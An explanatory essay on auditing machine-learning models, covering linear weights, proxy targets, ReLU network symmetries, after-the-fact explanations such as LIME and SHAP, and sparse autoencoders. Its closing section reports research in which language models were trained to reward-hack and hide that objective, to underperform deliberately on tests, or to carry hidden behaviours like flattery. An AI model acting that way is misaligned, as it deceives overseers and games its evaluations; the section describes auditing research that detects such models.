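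Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues' remedy for linear models amounts to measuring how each feature varies with the model's output. In the two-sensor example, only the informative sensor varies with the output, so the other sensor's misleading weight of 2 becomes 0. This again requires data as well as weights. The 2026 paper argues that generalised additive models, such as the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, have the same weakness, and that no model is simple enough to interpret safely without knowing how its training data arose.

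### Units and unreadable features

The size of a weight also depends on the unit of measurement. In *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) imagine a cancer model with a weight of 0.3 on tumour size in square millimetres and 0.5 on percentage growth, so growth seems to matter more. Measuring size in square centimetres instead changes its weight to 30, which makes size seem more important although every prediction stays the same.

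Converting all features to a common scale, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation, removes this problem. Each weight then measures how much a typical difference between people in that feature changes the score, so the weights depend on which people the developer used to measure the spread. A lender with only wealthy customers would get a different ranking of the features from one with customers of all incomes, even if both used the same formula.

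Huber and colleagues go further and argue that a weighted sum of unlike quantities, such as blood pressure and temperature, hardly counts as an explanation because it has no physical meaning. This seems too strong for an audit, because multiplying each feature by its weight converts it into points of the score, which an auditor can add and compare, as in the loan example.

Features that no person can interpret are a more serious obstacle. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) point out that reading weights requires features that people can describe in a few words or less. Linear models often need features that are harder to describe in order to be accurate. A deep network can learn useful combinations from raw or lightly processed data, while the developer of a linear model has to construct them in advance. In Lipton's earlier work on hospital records with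 missing measurements, linear models came close to a deep network's performance only when they used features that were hard to interpret.

Lipton also argues that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than a linear model with very many features, so linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep ones. In 2013 engineers at Google described an extreme example, a logistic regression system that predicted clicks on advertisements from inputs that could have billions of dimensions. An auditor who read one weight per second would need more than thirty years to read a billion. She could look up the weight on a feature she already suspected, and only a few hundred features would be active for any one advertisement. But she could not read through the whole list to find something unexpected, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma.

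### Whether people notice the errors

Even a short list of meaningful weights helps only if its readers notice what is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and everyone who had the model saw the same predictions. Only some of them also saw its weights. The researchers presented the model as using either two features or all eight. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, a fifth group had no model.

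After ten practice flats, each participant assessed twelve more. For each one, participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats were deliberately included because the model priced them far too high. It added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One of these flats was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

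People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood how it worked. On ordinary flats, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed theirs, although most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. On the real flat with two bathrooms, people without a model gave the best estimates, and people who saw the weights gave the worst. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, produced similar results.

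In the third experiment, seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the model's errors. Its 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model and could then revise them. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout of the flats. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed half of the participants a warning in red that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again did worse if they saw the weights, but with it there was no significant difference.

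The results support the distraction theory but don't settle it, because people who knew the weights in the first two experiments may also have anchored on their own accurate guess of the model's inflated price. The study covers one task, and its participants were members of the public estimating prices, so its results apply more to a caseworker who uses a score than to a trained auditor. The researchers designed the traps by reading the weights. They saw that the model added 350,000 dollars per bathroom and worked out which flats it would overprice. An auditor can also use the weights to find cases where the model would fail, before anyone has to decide about a particular person. The third experiment suggests asking caseworkers for their own assessment before they see the score.

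### The wrong target

A reader could avoid all of these mistakes and still approve a harmful model, because the weights don't show whether its target is the right one. The best-known example is a commercial risk score that US health systems use to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines this score with unusually good access to data. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like it to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

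The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who had the same score, and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, which the health systems treated as a measure of illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

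Suppose such a score were a short linear model with features for past costs, diagnoses and prescriptions. An auditor who read the weights would find nothing odd, since past costs do predict future costs. Removing race from the features would not help either, because the bias was in the outcome the model had learned to predict. A test of how accurately the model predicted costs would also have been reassuring. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a separate measure of health to compare with the score. They note that outside researchers can often document a disparity, but can only guess at its cause without the training data, the objective and the prediction method. In this case, a single line of documentation could have supplied the decisive fact that the score predicted cost.

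### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid most of these problems when it built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in June 2025. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model, so staff could see how each of its 15 features affected the score. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

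When the city tested the model on past cases, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap shrank. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city abandoned the project. Its staff could always see how the model calculated each score, but they found out whom it treated unfairly only by counting the wrongly flagged applicants in each group.

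## Why the same reading fails inside a deep network

The staff in Amsterdam could see how each feature affected a score because every feature in their model had its own curve. An auditor with white-box access can print all of a deep network's weights, but no single weight or curve describes what a feature does. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why.

### A network with two inputs

Suppose a lender wants to flag applications in which either the applicant's address or the applicant's bank account is abroad, but not both. Let x₁ be 1 for a foreign address and x₂ be 1 for a foreign account, and let them be 0 otherwise. This network does the job:

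h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The intermediate values h₁ and h₂ are *hidden units*. The function max(0, z), called a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. It is the nonlinear step between the layers, and without it the network would reduce to one weighted sum, 2 − x₁ − x₂. The example comes from the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, and Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce it in their lecture slides, *Introduction To RNN & BackPropagation*.

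| Foreign address (x₁) | Foreign account (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A foreign address raises y from 0 to 1 if the account is at home, and lowers y from 1 to 0 if the account is abroad. But every first-layer weight is +1, so a person who read them like the weights of a linear model would wrongly conclude that a foreign address always raises the score. No single number answers the inputs question of how much a feature counts.

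Multiplying the weights along each route through the network doesn't help much. The address reaches y through h₁ with a weight of 1 × 1 = 1 and through h₂ with a weight of 1 × (−2) = −2, for a total of −1. This total is correct only when both hidden units are above zero. Approximating the network with a linear model is worse. *6 deep feedforward networks*, a set of notes on the textbook's chapter, points out that the best linear fit to these four cases has weights of zero and always gives ½. An auditor who relied on this fit would conclude that addresses and accounts don't matter.

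An auditor can understand this particular network without the weights, because the table lists its output for every possible input. The auditor could also write it as y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, where the last term is a pair term like those in the pneumonia model. But a table for thirty yes-or-no features would have more than a billion rows. A patient auditor could check all 435 pairs of those features, but a deep network's output can also depend on combinations of three or more.

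### Different weights, identical decisions

For a linear model, the scores determine the weights. An imaginary applicant whose features are all 0 gets the intercept as a score, and changing one feature to 1 adds that feature's weight. Two linear models that give every possible applicant the same score must therefore have the same weights. The two models that split the credit differently between income and tax gave nearly everyone the same score, but they would have scored a borrower with a high income and a low tax bill differently.

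Two networks can agree on every possible applicant and still have different weights. One way to produce such a pair is to swap the hidden units, so that h₁ becomes h₂ and the reverse. Another is to multiply everything that goes into h₂ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

h₂ = max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

y = h₁ − 0.2h₂

If the address and the account are both abroad, h₂ is now 10 instead of 1, and y is still 2 − 2 = 0. Half of the first-layer weights have grown from 1 to 10 without changing any decision.

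*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes both changes, reordering and scaling, for networks of any size. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d units has d! possible orders and d freely chosen scaling factors. For 40 units, the number of orders has 48 digits. Reordering works with any nonlinear step. Scaling works with the ReLU because max(0, cz) equals c × max(0, z) for any positive c, but fails with some smooth alternatives.

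An auditor could deal with both by adopting a convention, such as scaling every unit to a standard size and then sorting the units. This would be enough for some networks, but in those with more units than they need, the weights can vary in other ways without changing the output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue these ways for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. One is to include a group of units that cancel out. Suppose a network has two units with identical incoming weights, including a large weight on ethnicity, and outgoing weights of 3 and −3. Its first layer would look alarming, although the two units together have no effect on any score.

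Theiss and colleagues also trained two-unit networks on the four-case problem from the example above, starting from random weights. They obtained six different networks, which belonged to two families. Both families gave the right answers in the four cases but computed different functions, so their answers would differ on other inputs.

The researchers then looked at the units' values, which an auditor might hope to use instead of the weights, and measured how similar these values were for each pair of inputs. Two larger networks that computed exactly the same function could have almost unrelated patterns of similarity, while networks that computed different functions could have closely matching patterns. Under certain conditions, the ambiguity disappears if training finds the version of the network with the smallest weights overall, but an auditor would have to establish that it had.

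### A separate linear model for each region

An auditor can recover a list of weights from a ReLU network, but the list is valid only for some inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the small network are shares between 0 and 1, such as the shares of an applicant's income and savings that come from abroad. If they add up to less than 1, h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. If they add up to more than 1, both units are above zero and y = 2 − x₁ − x₂, so the weight on x₁ changes from +1 to −1.

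Larger ReLU networks work in the same way. For any input, each unit is either on (above zero) or off, and as long as no unit switches, the network is a linear model. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the general formula. With two hidden layers, the weights in a region are

w = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the tables of weights in successive layers, and multiplying by D₁ and D₂ removes the units that are off.

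For this reason, *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) classes ReLU networks as locally interpretable, with no need for a separate method to explain them. This is a fair objection to the third premise of the argument for readable models, that nobody can read the reasons for a decision from a deep network's weights. For a single refused applicant, an auditor can calculate exactly which weights the network applied. But she can't then compare him with the average applicant as in the loan example. The average applicant will often be in another region, where different weights apply, so the contributions of the features would no longer add up to the difference between the two scores.

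The number of regions is the main difficulty. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on FICO credit data with 9,871 cases and 35 features. The roughly 7,900 cases used for training fell into 7,423 regions, so the network had almost one linear model per applicant. Writing out these models takes about 267,000 numbers, more than forty times as many as the network contains.

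In 98.2 per cent of the regions, there was only one applicant or all the applicants had the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues doubt that the weights in such regions are reliable, and they leave these regions out when plotting how a feature's weight varies. The remaining regions contain at most about 600 of the 7,900 applicants. They recommend merging small or similar regions with their neighbours, which gives a simpler model and sometimes a more accurate one. Merging would help an auditor only if the lender switched to the merged model, since otherwise she would be auditing a model that nobody uses.

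Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, measured the size of the regions in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each of the 10,000 test images fell into a different region. For the median image, changing the brightness of one well-chosen pixel by about 0.005 was enough to enter another region. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the usual 256 shades of grey. When the researchers changed the training to reward larger regions, the change needed grew tenfold at the same accuracy, or thirtyfold with accuracy one percentage point lower. Even with the thirtyfold increase, the images fell into 8,523 regions.

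These counts don't prove that the networks treat similar cases erratically, because the weights in neighbouring regions may be almost the same, but an auditor can't assume that they are. The weights in a region are also the network's *gradient* there, the rates at which the output changes with each input. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so one reading is enough. Lipton warns that with a deep network, moving a single pixel may produce a very different gradient. Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) that an auditor can learn nothing about a model's other predictions from its gradient at one point without already knowing that the model is simple in some respect, for example that its gradient changes slowly.

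### Embeddings and superposition

In the credit network, each local weight belongs to one of 35 inputs that a person can name. But many networks have inputs that are not quantities, such as words, postcodes or posts on a platform. Engineers usually give each of these an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often dozens or hundreds long. Training adjusts these numbers along with the weights, and the individual numbers have no names.

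Suppose a recommender system has two numbers for each user and two for each post, and it scores a pair by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A user with (3, 1) and a post with (2, 4) get a score of 6 + 4 = 10. If the engineers treat each list as a point on a map and turn the whole map by 90 degrees, the user becomes (−1, 3) and the post (−4, 2), and the score is still 4 + 6 = 10. Turning the map by any angle leaves every pair's score unchanged. Since all these versions fit the data equally well, the first number need not stand for an interest in sport or anything else with a name. If the numbers go into a layer of hidden units instead, different weights in that layer can compensate for the turn.

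Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, describe the parameters of deep models as often "abstract and disconnected from the real world". An auditor can therefore know every input and still be unable to read the weights. *From Feature Interaction to Feature Generation* (2025) describes a model that combines more than 500 features of users, advertisements and their context, and is in use on one of the world's largest advertising platforms. The platform could list every feature, but the rest of the network receives embeddings of the features rather than the features themselves.

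Hidden units can be hard to name for another reason, which researchers call *superposition*. A network can keep track of more concepts than it has units if few of the concepts occur together. Suppose x₁ is 1 for posts about cricket and x₂ is 1 for posts about pensions, and the network has only one unit for both:

a = x₁ − x₂

The next layer can recover cricket as max(0, a) and pensions as max(0, −a). This fails only when a post is about both, because a is then 0 and the network treats the post as being about neither. If each subject occurs independently in one post in a hundred, both occur together in one post in ten thousand, so the error adds little to the training loss.

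Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements without anyone designing them. Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had described a unit in an image-recognition network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The weight on such a unit can't be read as the weight on a single concept. An auditor searching a lender's network for a gender unit might find none, even if the network held information about gender across many units that also had other uses.

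### Rankers without named features

Platforms have adopted such networks because they increase clicks and sales. The logistic regression that Google used in 2013 to predict clicks on advertisements was too big to read through, but each weight still belonged to one input. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016), by Cheng and colleagues at Google, describes adding a deep network to the ranker in the company's app store. The existing ranker was a logistic regression with combinations of features that engineers had chosen, such as having installed one particular app and now seeing another. In a live test, adding the network raised the rate at which users acquired apps by 3.9 per cent.

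More recent rankers use the *transformer*, the type of network behind language models. It processes a sequence of items, such as the products a person has looked at, and calculates from those items how much each should influence the others. These influences differ from user to user, so they do not appear in the list of weights that an operator could publish. *Scaling Transformers for Discriminative Recommendation via Generative Pretraining* (2025) describes how the shopping site AliExpress added small transformers to a ranker that already had hundreds of features and trained on new data every day. They replaced the part that processed each user's past items, and the results improved in live use.

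*LazFormer* (2026) describes a two-week test on the homepage of a large shopping platform. The engineers increased the ranker from three transformer layers to five and gave it longer user histories. Orders rose by 3.38 per cent and the value of sales by 9.85 per cent. Some companies have moved to *generative* recommenders, which predict the next item much as a language model predicts the next word. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a 15-day test of one on the wholesale site 1688 in September and October 2026. The generative recommender raised the value of sales by 25.3 per cent over a traditional one.

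Of these tests, only Google's used logistic regression as its baseline. LazFormer's baseline was already a transformer-like network, and the test on 1688 compared two whole systems. The large gains of 2026 therefore don't show how much a platform would lose by returning to a readable ranker.

The companies also gain from using more of each person's history. *GEMs* (2026) found that people spent more time with a recommender that used a longer history than with one that used only their last 256 interactions. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes live tests of three models built on user histories. All three improved results for people with short, medium and long histories, with the largest gains for those with long ones.

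The training data in *UniSGR-V2* (2026) come from the shopping site Lazada, and each entry in a user's history is easy to read. The data record four kinds of action: viewing a page, clicking, adding something to the basket and paying. They cover 6.46 million users and 7.53 million items, so there are about 30 million possible combinations of action and item.

In a linear model, someone has to define each feature, such as the number of pushchairs viewed this month, and an auditor can then inspect its weight. A raw history has no such features. Its fortieth entry may be a pushchair for one person and a phone case for another, so a weight on that entry would mean nothing. A network can infer from a combination of purchases that a customer is pregnant, although nobody has defined pregnancy as a feature. Without that feature, an auditor cannot look up whether the ranker uses pregnancy, and an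 operator cannot stop it by deleting the feature. X's ranker has the same problem.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Operators could publish the weights of all these networks, but whether that would help depends on what makes a system opaque. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguished three causes of opacity.

*Secrecy* means that an operator deliberately withholds information, for instance to protect a trade secret or to prevent people from gaming the system. The operator can end it by disclosing the information, as the French benefits agency did when it released most of the variable names it had at first blacked out.

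*Lack of expertise* means the information is available but most people can't read it. Few benefit claimants could have worked out their scores from the published code. Disclosure helps them only if somebody with the right training reads the code on their behalf, as La Quadrature du Net did. Operators may need help too, since the agency's reading note confused an odds ratio with a ratio of probabilities.

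Burrell's third cause is *complexity*, a mismatch between calculations in very many dimensions and the way people reason. Neither publishing the model nor ordinary expertise removes this mismatch. An engineer with all of the roughly 6,400 numbers in the FICO network could reproduce any of its decisions but could not say in general how much a late payment counts.

Disclosure is still useful when a model is complex. An auditor with a copy of the network can run it on any number of cases and calculate the exact local weights for each. Much of the information about a complex model is also short and readable, including its data sources, the outcome it predicts (cost, for the US health score) and the rule that turns its predictions into decisions. A regulator who orders disclosure should ask for these items by name, because an operator could otherwise comply by handing over millions of weights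 and keep the readable parts secret.

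## What explanations of a deep network give an auditor

An auditor who cannot read a deep network can use a separate method to describe individual outputs in terms of the inputs. Researchers call the result an *after-the-fact explanation*. It is usually a short list of features with a number beside each. The list looks like the weights of a linear model, but the numbers mean something different, and their meaning depends on the method.

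### Surrogates, Shapley values and gradients

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small linear model around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model that someone can query. The auditor supplies a case, such as a refused application. The software creates thousands of variants by changing or removing features, obtains the model's score for each, and finds the linear model g that minimises

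Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the network's score for variant z, and π(z) is larger the more z resembles the original case. A cap on the number of features gives the auditor a short list of features with their weights. The auditor can also measure how closely g matches the network near the original case.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied their explanation method, LIME, to a program that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was right about 94 per cent of the posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because the held-back posts had the same pattern.

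*SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between one person's score and the average score of a reference population among the person's features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The auditor supplies the model, the case and the reference population. The software starts from the population's average score, reveals the person's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected score. That change depends on the order in which features are revealed, so the method averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

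If a linear model's features are independent, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, as in the loan example.

The two-unit network flags applications with either a foreign address or a foreign account, but not both. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.5. For an applicant with a foreign address and a home account, revealing the address first leaves the average at 0.5. Revealing the account then raises it to 1, so the account gets a credit of 0.5. In the opposite order, the address gets that credit. SHAP averages the two orders, so each input gets a value of +0.25. If both the address and the account are foreign, the output is 0 and each value is −0.25.

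With 35 features there are about 34 billion sets of revealed features, so the software uses only a sample of them. It also has to fill in values for the unrevealed features, and it usually draws these as if all features were independent. Some of the resulting applicants would have a high income and a tiny tax bill, a combination the lender may never have seen.

*Gradient methods* use the network's internal calculations. The auditor supplies the network and a case, and gets the rate at which the output changes with each input. For a ReLU network, these rates are the local weights described earlier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the case. Multiplying each input's average gradient by the difference between its values in the case and the baseline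 gives that input's share of the change in output.

### Conflicting explanations of the same application

An auditor can work out all these methods by hand for the two-unit network. The LIME figures in the table come from a fit to the four possible cases. In the first row, the fit halves a case's weight for each input on which it differs from the applicant. The first number in each cell is for the address and the second is for the account.

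| Method | Foreign address, home account (y = 1) | Both abroad (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, similar cases count more | +0.33, −0.33 | −0.33, −0.33 |
| LIME, all cases count equally | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| SHAP | +0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Gradient | undefined, as two regions meet here | −1, −1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | +1, 0 | 0, 0 |

For the first applicant's account, LIME gives a negative number, SHAP a positive one and integrated gradients zero. All three are calculated correctly. LIME estimates the effect of moving the account abroad, which would lower the output. SHAP compares this applicant, whose account is at home, with applicants whose accounts are unknown. Integrated gradients assigns the account zero because it has the same value in the baseline.

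For the second applicant, integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to both inputs. The gradient is +1 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second half, so they cancel. Yet changing either input alone would get the application flagged. An auditor who received only this explanation might conclude that neither input mattered.

An auditor should ask an operator which method produced an explanation, which baseline or neighbourhood it used, and what the numbers measure. Even with those answers, repeated runs may give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines LIME and warns that fitting its small linear model introduces uncertainties that users should not overlook.

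### What an attribution cannot establish

Auditors often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail completely at this. The theorem covers any method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the numbers it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone.

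The theorem has two further conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include values outside the range the auditor is asking about. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with different behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. The two-unit network has yes-or-no inputs, so it doesn't meet the first condition and only illustrates the problem.

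Suppose an auditor uses the attribution for income to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Any rule she uses has a guaranteed probability of being right when the score would rise, and another when it would fall. Under these conditions the two probabilities add up to at most 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

If a model uses only income, the attribution for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. Two such models could give the same score at every income between 25,000 and 35,000 euros, rising with income, but score people who earn 200,000 differently. Because that difference can change the average score, an applicant on 30,000 could have a positive attribution under one model and a negative one under the other.

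The theorem rules out inferring local behaviour from the attribution alone. It does not make a SHAP value wrong as an account of how a score differs from the average. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because they are not flexible enough, and it may not apply when an auditor knows more about the model, for example that its score never falls as income rises. For a small enough change, the plain gradient gives the right answer.

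A worst case need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took twenty cases from it. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and compared the effect on the output with what the attributions implied. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying both which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

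Their recommended alternative is to change the feature and query the model again, as often as necessary. LIME and the general form of SHAP also work by querying the model, so an auditor with enough access to compute them could run this direct test instead.

Correlated features cause another problem for lists that rank features by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated and equally good models disagree. In the earlier example of income and tax paid, a ranking faithful to each of the two models has to change when the lender switches between them. A ranking that stays the same has to misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

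Rizzo and colleagues distinguish *faithfulness*, whether an explanation describes how the model works, from *plausibility*, whether it convinces the reader. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a simple test of faithfulness for explanations that highlight parts of an image. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, which destroys what it has learned, and checks whether the explanation changes. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the highlighting from plain gradients changed greatly. When the method multiplied the gradient by the input, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout, and integrated gradients gave very similar results. A viewer would find the outline plausible, but much of it came from the photograph rather than the network.

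An operator who supplies the explanations can also make a harmful model look harmless, so after-the-fact explanations are best used as leads to check. The word "Posting" was a good lead because anyone could check it by counting the posts that contained it, or by deleting it and running the classifier again.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that if a simple explanation always agreed with the complex model, the operator could use the explanation as the model, and if it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about some people. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in one case in ten, and a refused applicant can't tell whether hers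 is one of them.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept much of this. They write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. But they think it is enough for the explanation to match the model near the case in question. Rudin disagrees when someone's liberty or livelihood is at stake.

The dilemma applies to explanations that stand in for the model. It is a weaker objection to a statement such as "with two fewer missed payments, the network would have approved this application". An auditor can test that statement by changing the input and rerunning the network, and it may be exactly true even if it can't be used to predict decisions about other applicants. It could help explain an individual decision, but not which inputs matter in general.

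Rudin's conclusion also depends on accuracy, since a less accurate model can harm people too. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on carefully prepared, structured data with meaningful features. One of her examples, a model with three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS.

A recent comparison on medical data supports her. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained four kinds of model on 25 facts about each stroke patient and tested them on about 7,600 patients who joined the trial later. The figures below are the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not.

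| Model | Death or dependency | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Boosted decision trees | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Neural network | 79.1% | 78.9% |

The logistic regression had curves for age, blood pressure and the delay before treatment, and two pair terms that the researchers had chosen in advance, so it was not the simplest possible one. The result also comes from only one dataset, and on one of the pneumonia datasets from the 1990s the neural network clearly did better. An auditor cannot learn from either result what a particular lender would lose by using a readable model. The lender can find out by training both kinds of model on its own data, and Rudin suggested requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

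Rudin's argument is much weaker for systems that rank posts, pictures or products, because photographs and raw user histories have no named features. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that explicitly interpretable recommenders often predict less well than unconstrained ones. Rudin does not limit her argument to tabular data, and has worked on image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. But a platform that wanted a readable ranker would first have to turn millions of user histories into named features, and would probably lose some of the information that makes its network accurate.

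### Looking for concepts inside the network

Instead of replacing the network, researchers can try to find concepts in its internal values. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the hidden values of the first. If x is the list of hidden values for one input, the autoencoder calculates

h = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = W′h + b′

Training adjusts the weight tables W and W′ and the constants b and b′ to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …). The first term keeps x̂ close to x, and the second keeps most entries of h at or near zero. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active. The list h is usually much longer than x, so different concepts can have their own entries. People in this field call these entries "features", although nobody put them into the model.

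An autoencoder could undo superposition in the unit that represented both cricket (a = 1) and pensions (a = −1). It could learn h₁ = max(0, a) and h₂ = max(0, −a), and recover a as h₁ − h₂. Each entry would then represent one subject, but a person would still have to work out which one, usually by looking at the posts that activate the entry most.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied the method to a small transformer that predicts the next film a person will watch. The transformer had 64 hidden values at each step and was trained only on viewing histories, without titles or genres. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 entries, of which about 100 were active at a time, and looked for the entry that best matched each of 19 genre labels. The average correlation between these entries and their genres was 0.44, compared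 with 0.20 for the best single units of the original network. The correlation was highest for horror, at 0.71, and lowest for crime, at 0.29. Other entries responded to Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series and films from the 1980s.

The researchers also changed the entries to see whether the network used them. When they set the science-fiction entry very high for one user, all the recommendations became science fiction. When they set it to −2 for another user, who had been getting only science fiction, the genre disappeared from the recommendations. Moderate changes usually reduced the measured accuracy by less than 10 per cent. These tests are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the concept affects what the system recommends.

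An auditor could use the same approach to check whether a shopping platform's ranker represents pregnancy. If she found an entry for it, she could change its value and see which products moved up. Finding none would prove little, because even a good match can miss most cases of a concept. The drama entry, for example, was active for only 37 per cent of dramas. If she had a sample of customers known to be pregnant, she could train a *linear probe*, a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden values. In the film experiment, probes trained on genre labels reached an average correlation of 0.7 and steered the recommendations about as well as the autoencoder did. But the autoencoder needs no labels, so it may reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

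Others have used the method to correct recommenders as well as interpret them. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applies it to popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular, and *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) uses it to make recommendations easier to steer. The film and music experiments used public data, networks far smaller than a commercial ranker, and genre labels to check the entries. Genres are much easier to label than pregnancy or political opinion.

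### Auditing games

The best way to learn whether such tools help an auditor is to give her a model with a known fault and not tell her what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access then looked for the objective, and three found it. In another auditing exercise that year, auditors with only black-box access could not identify the models that deliberately did badly in tests.

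Such games need many skilled people, who cannot play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of a language model, four with each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers repeated the run 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

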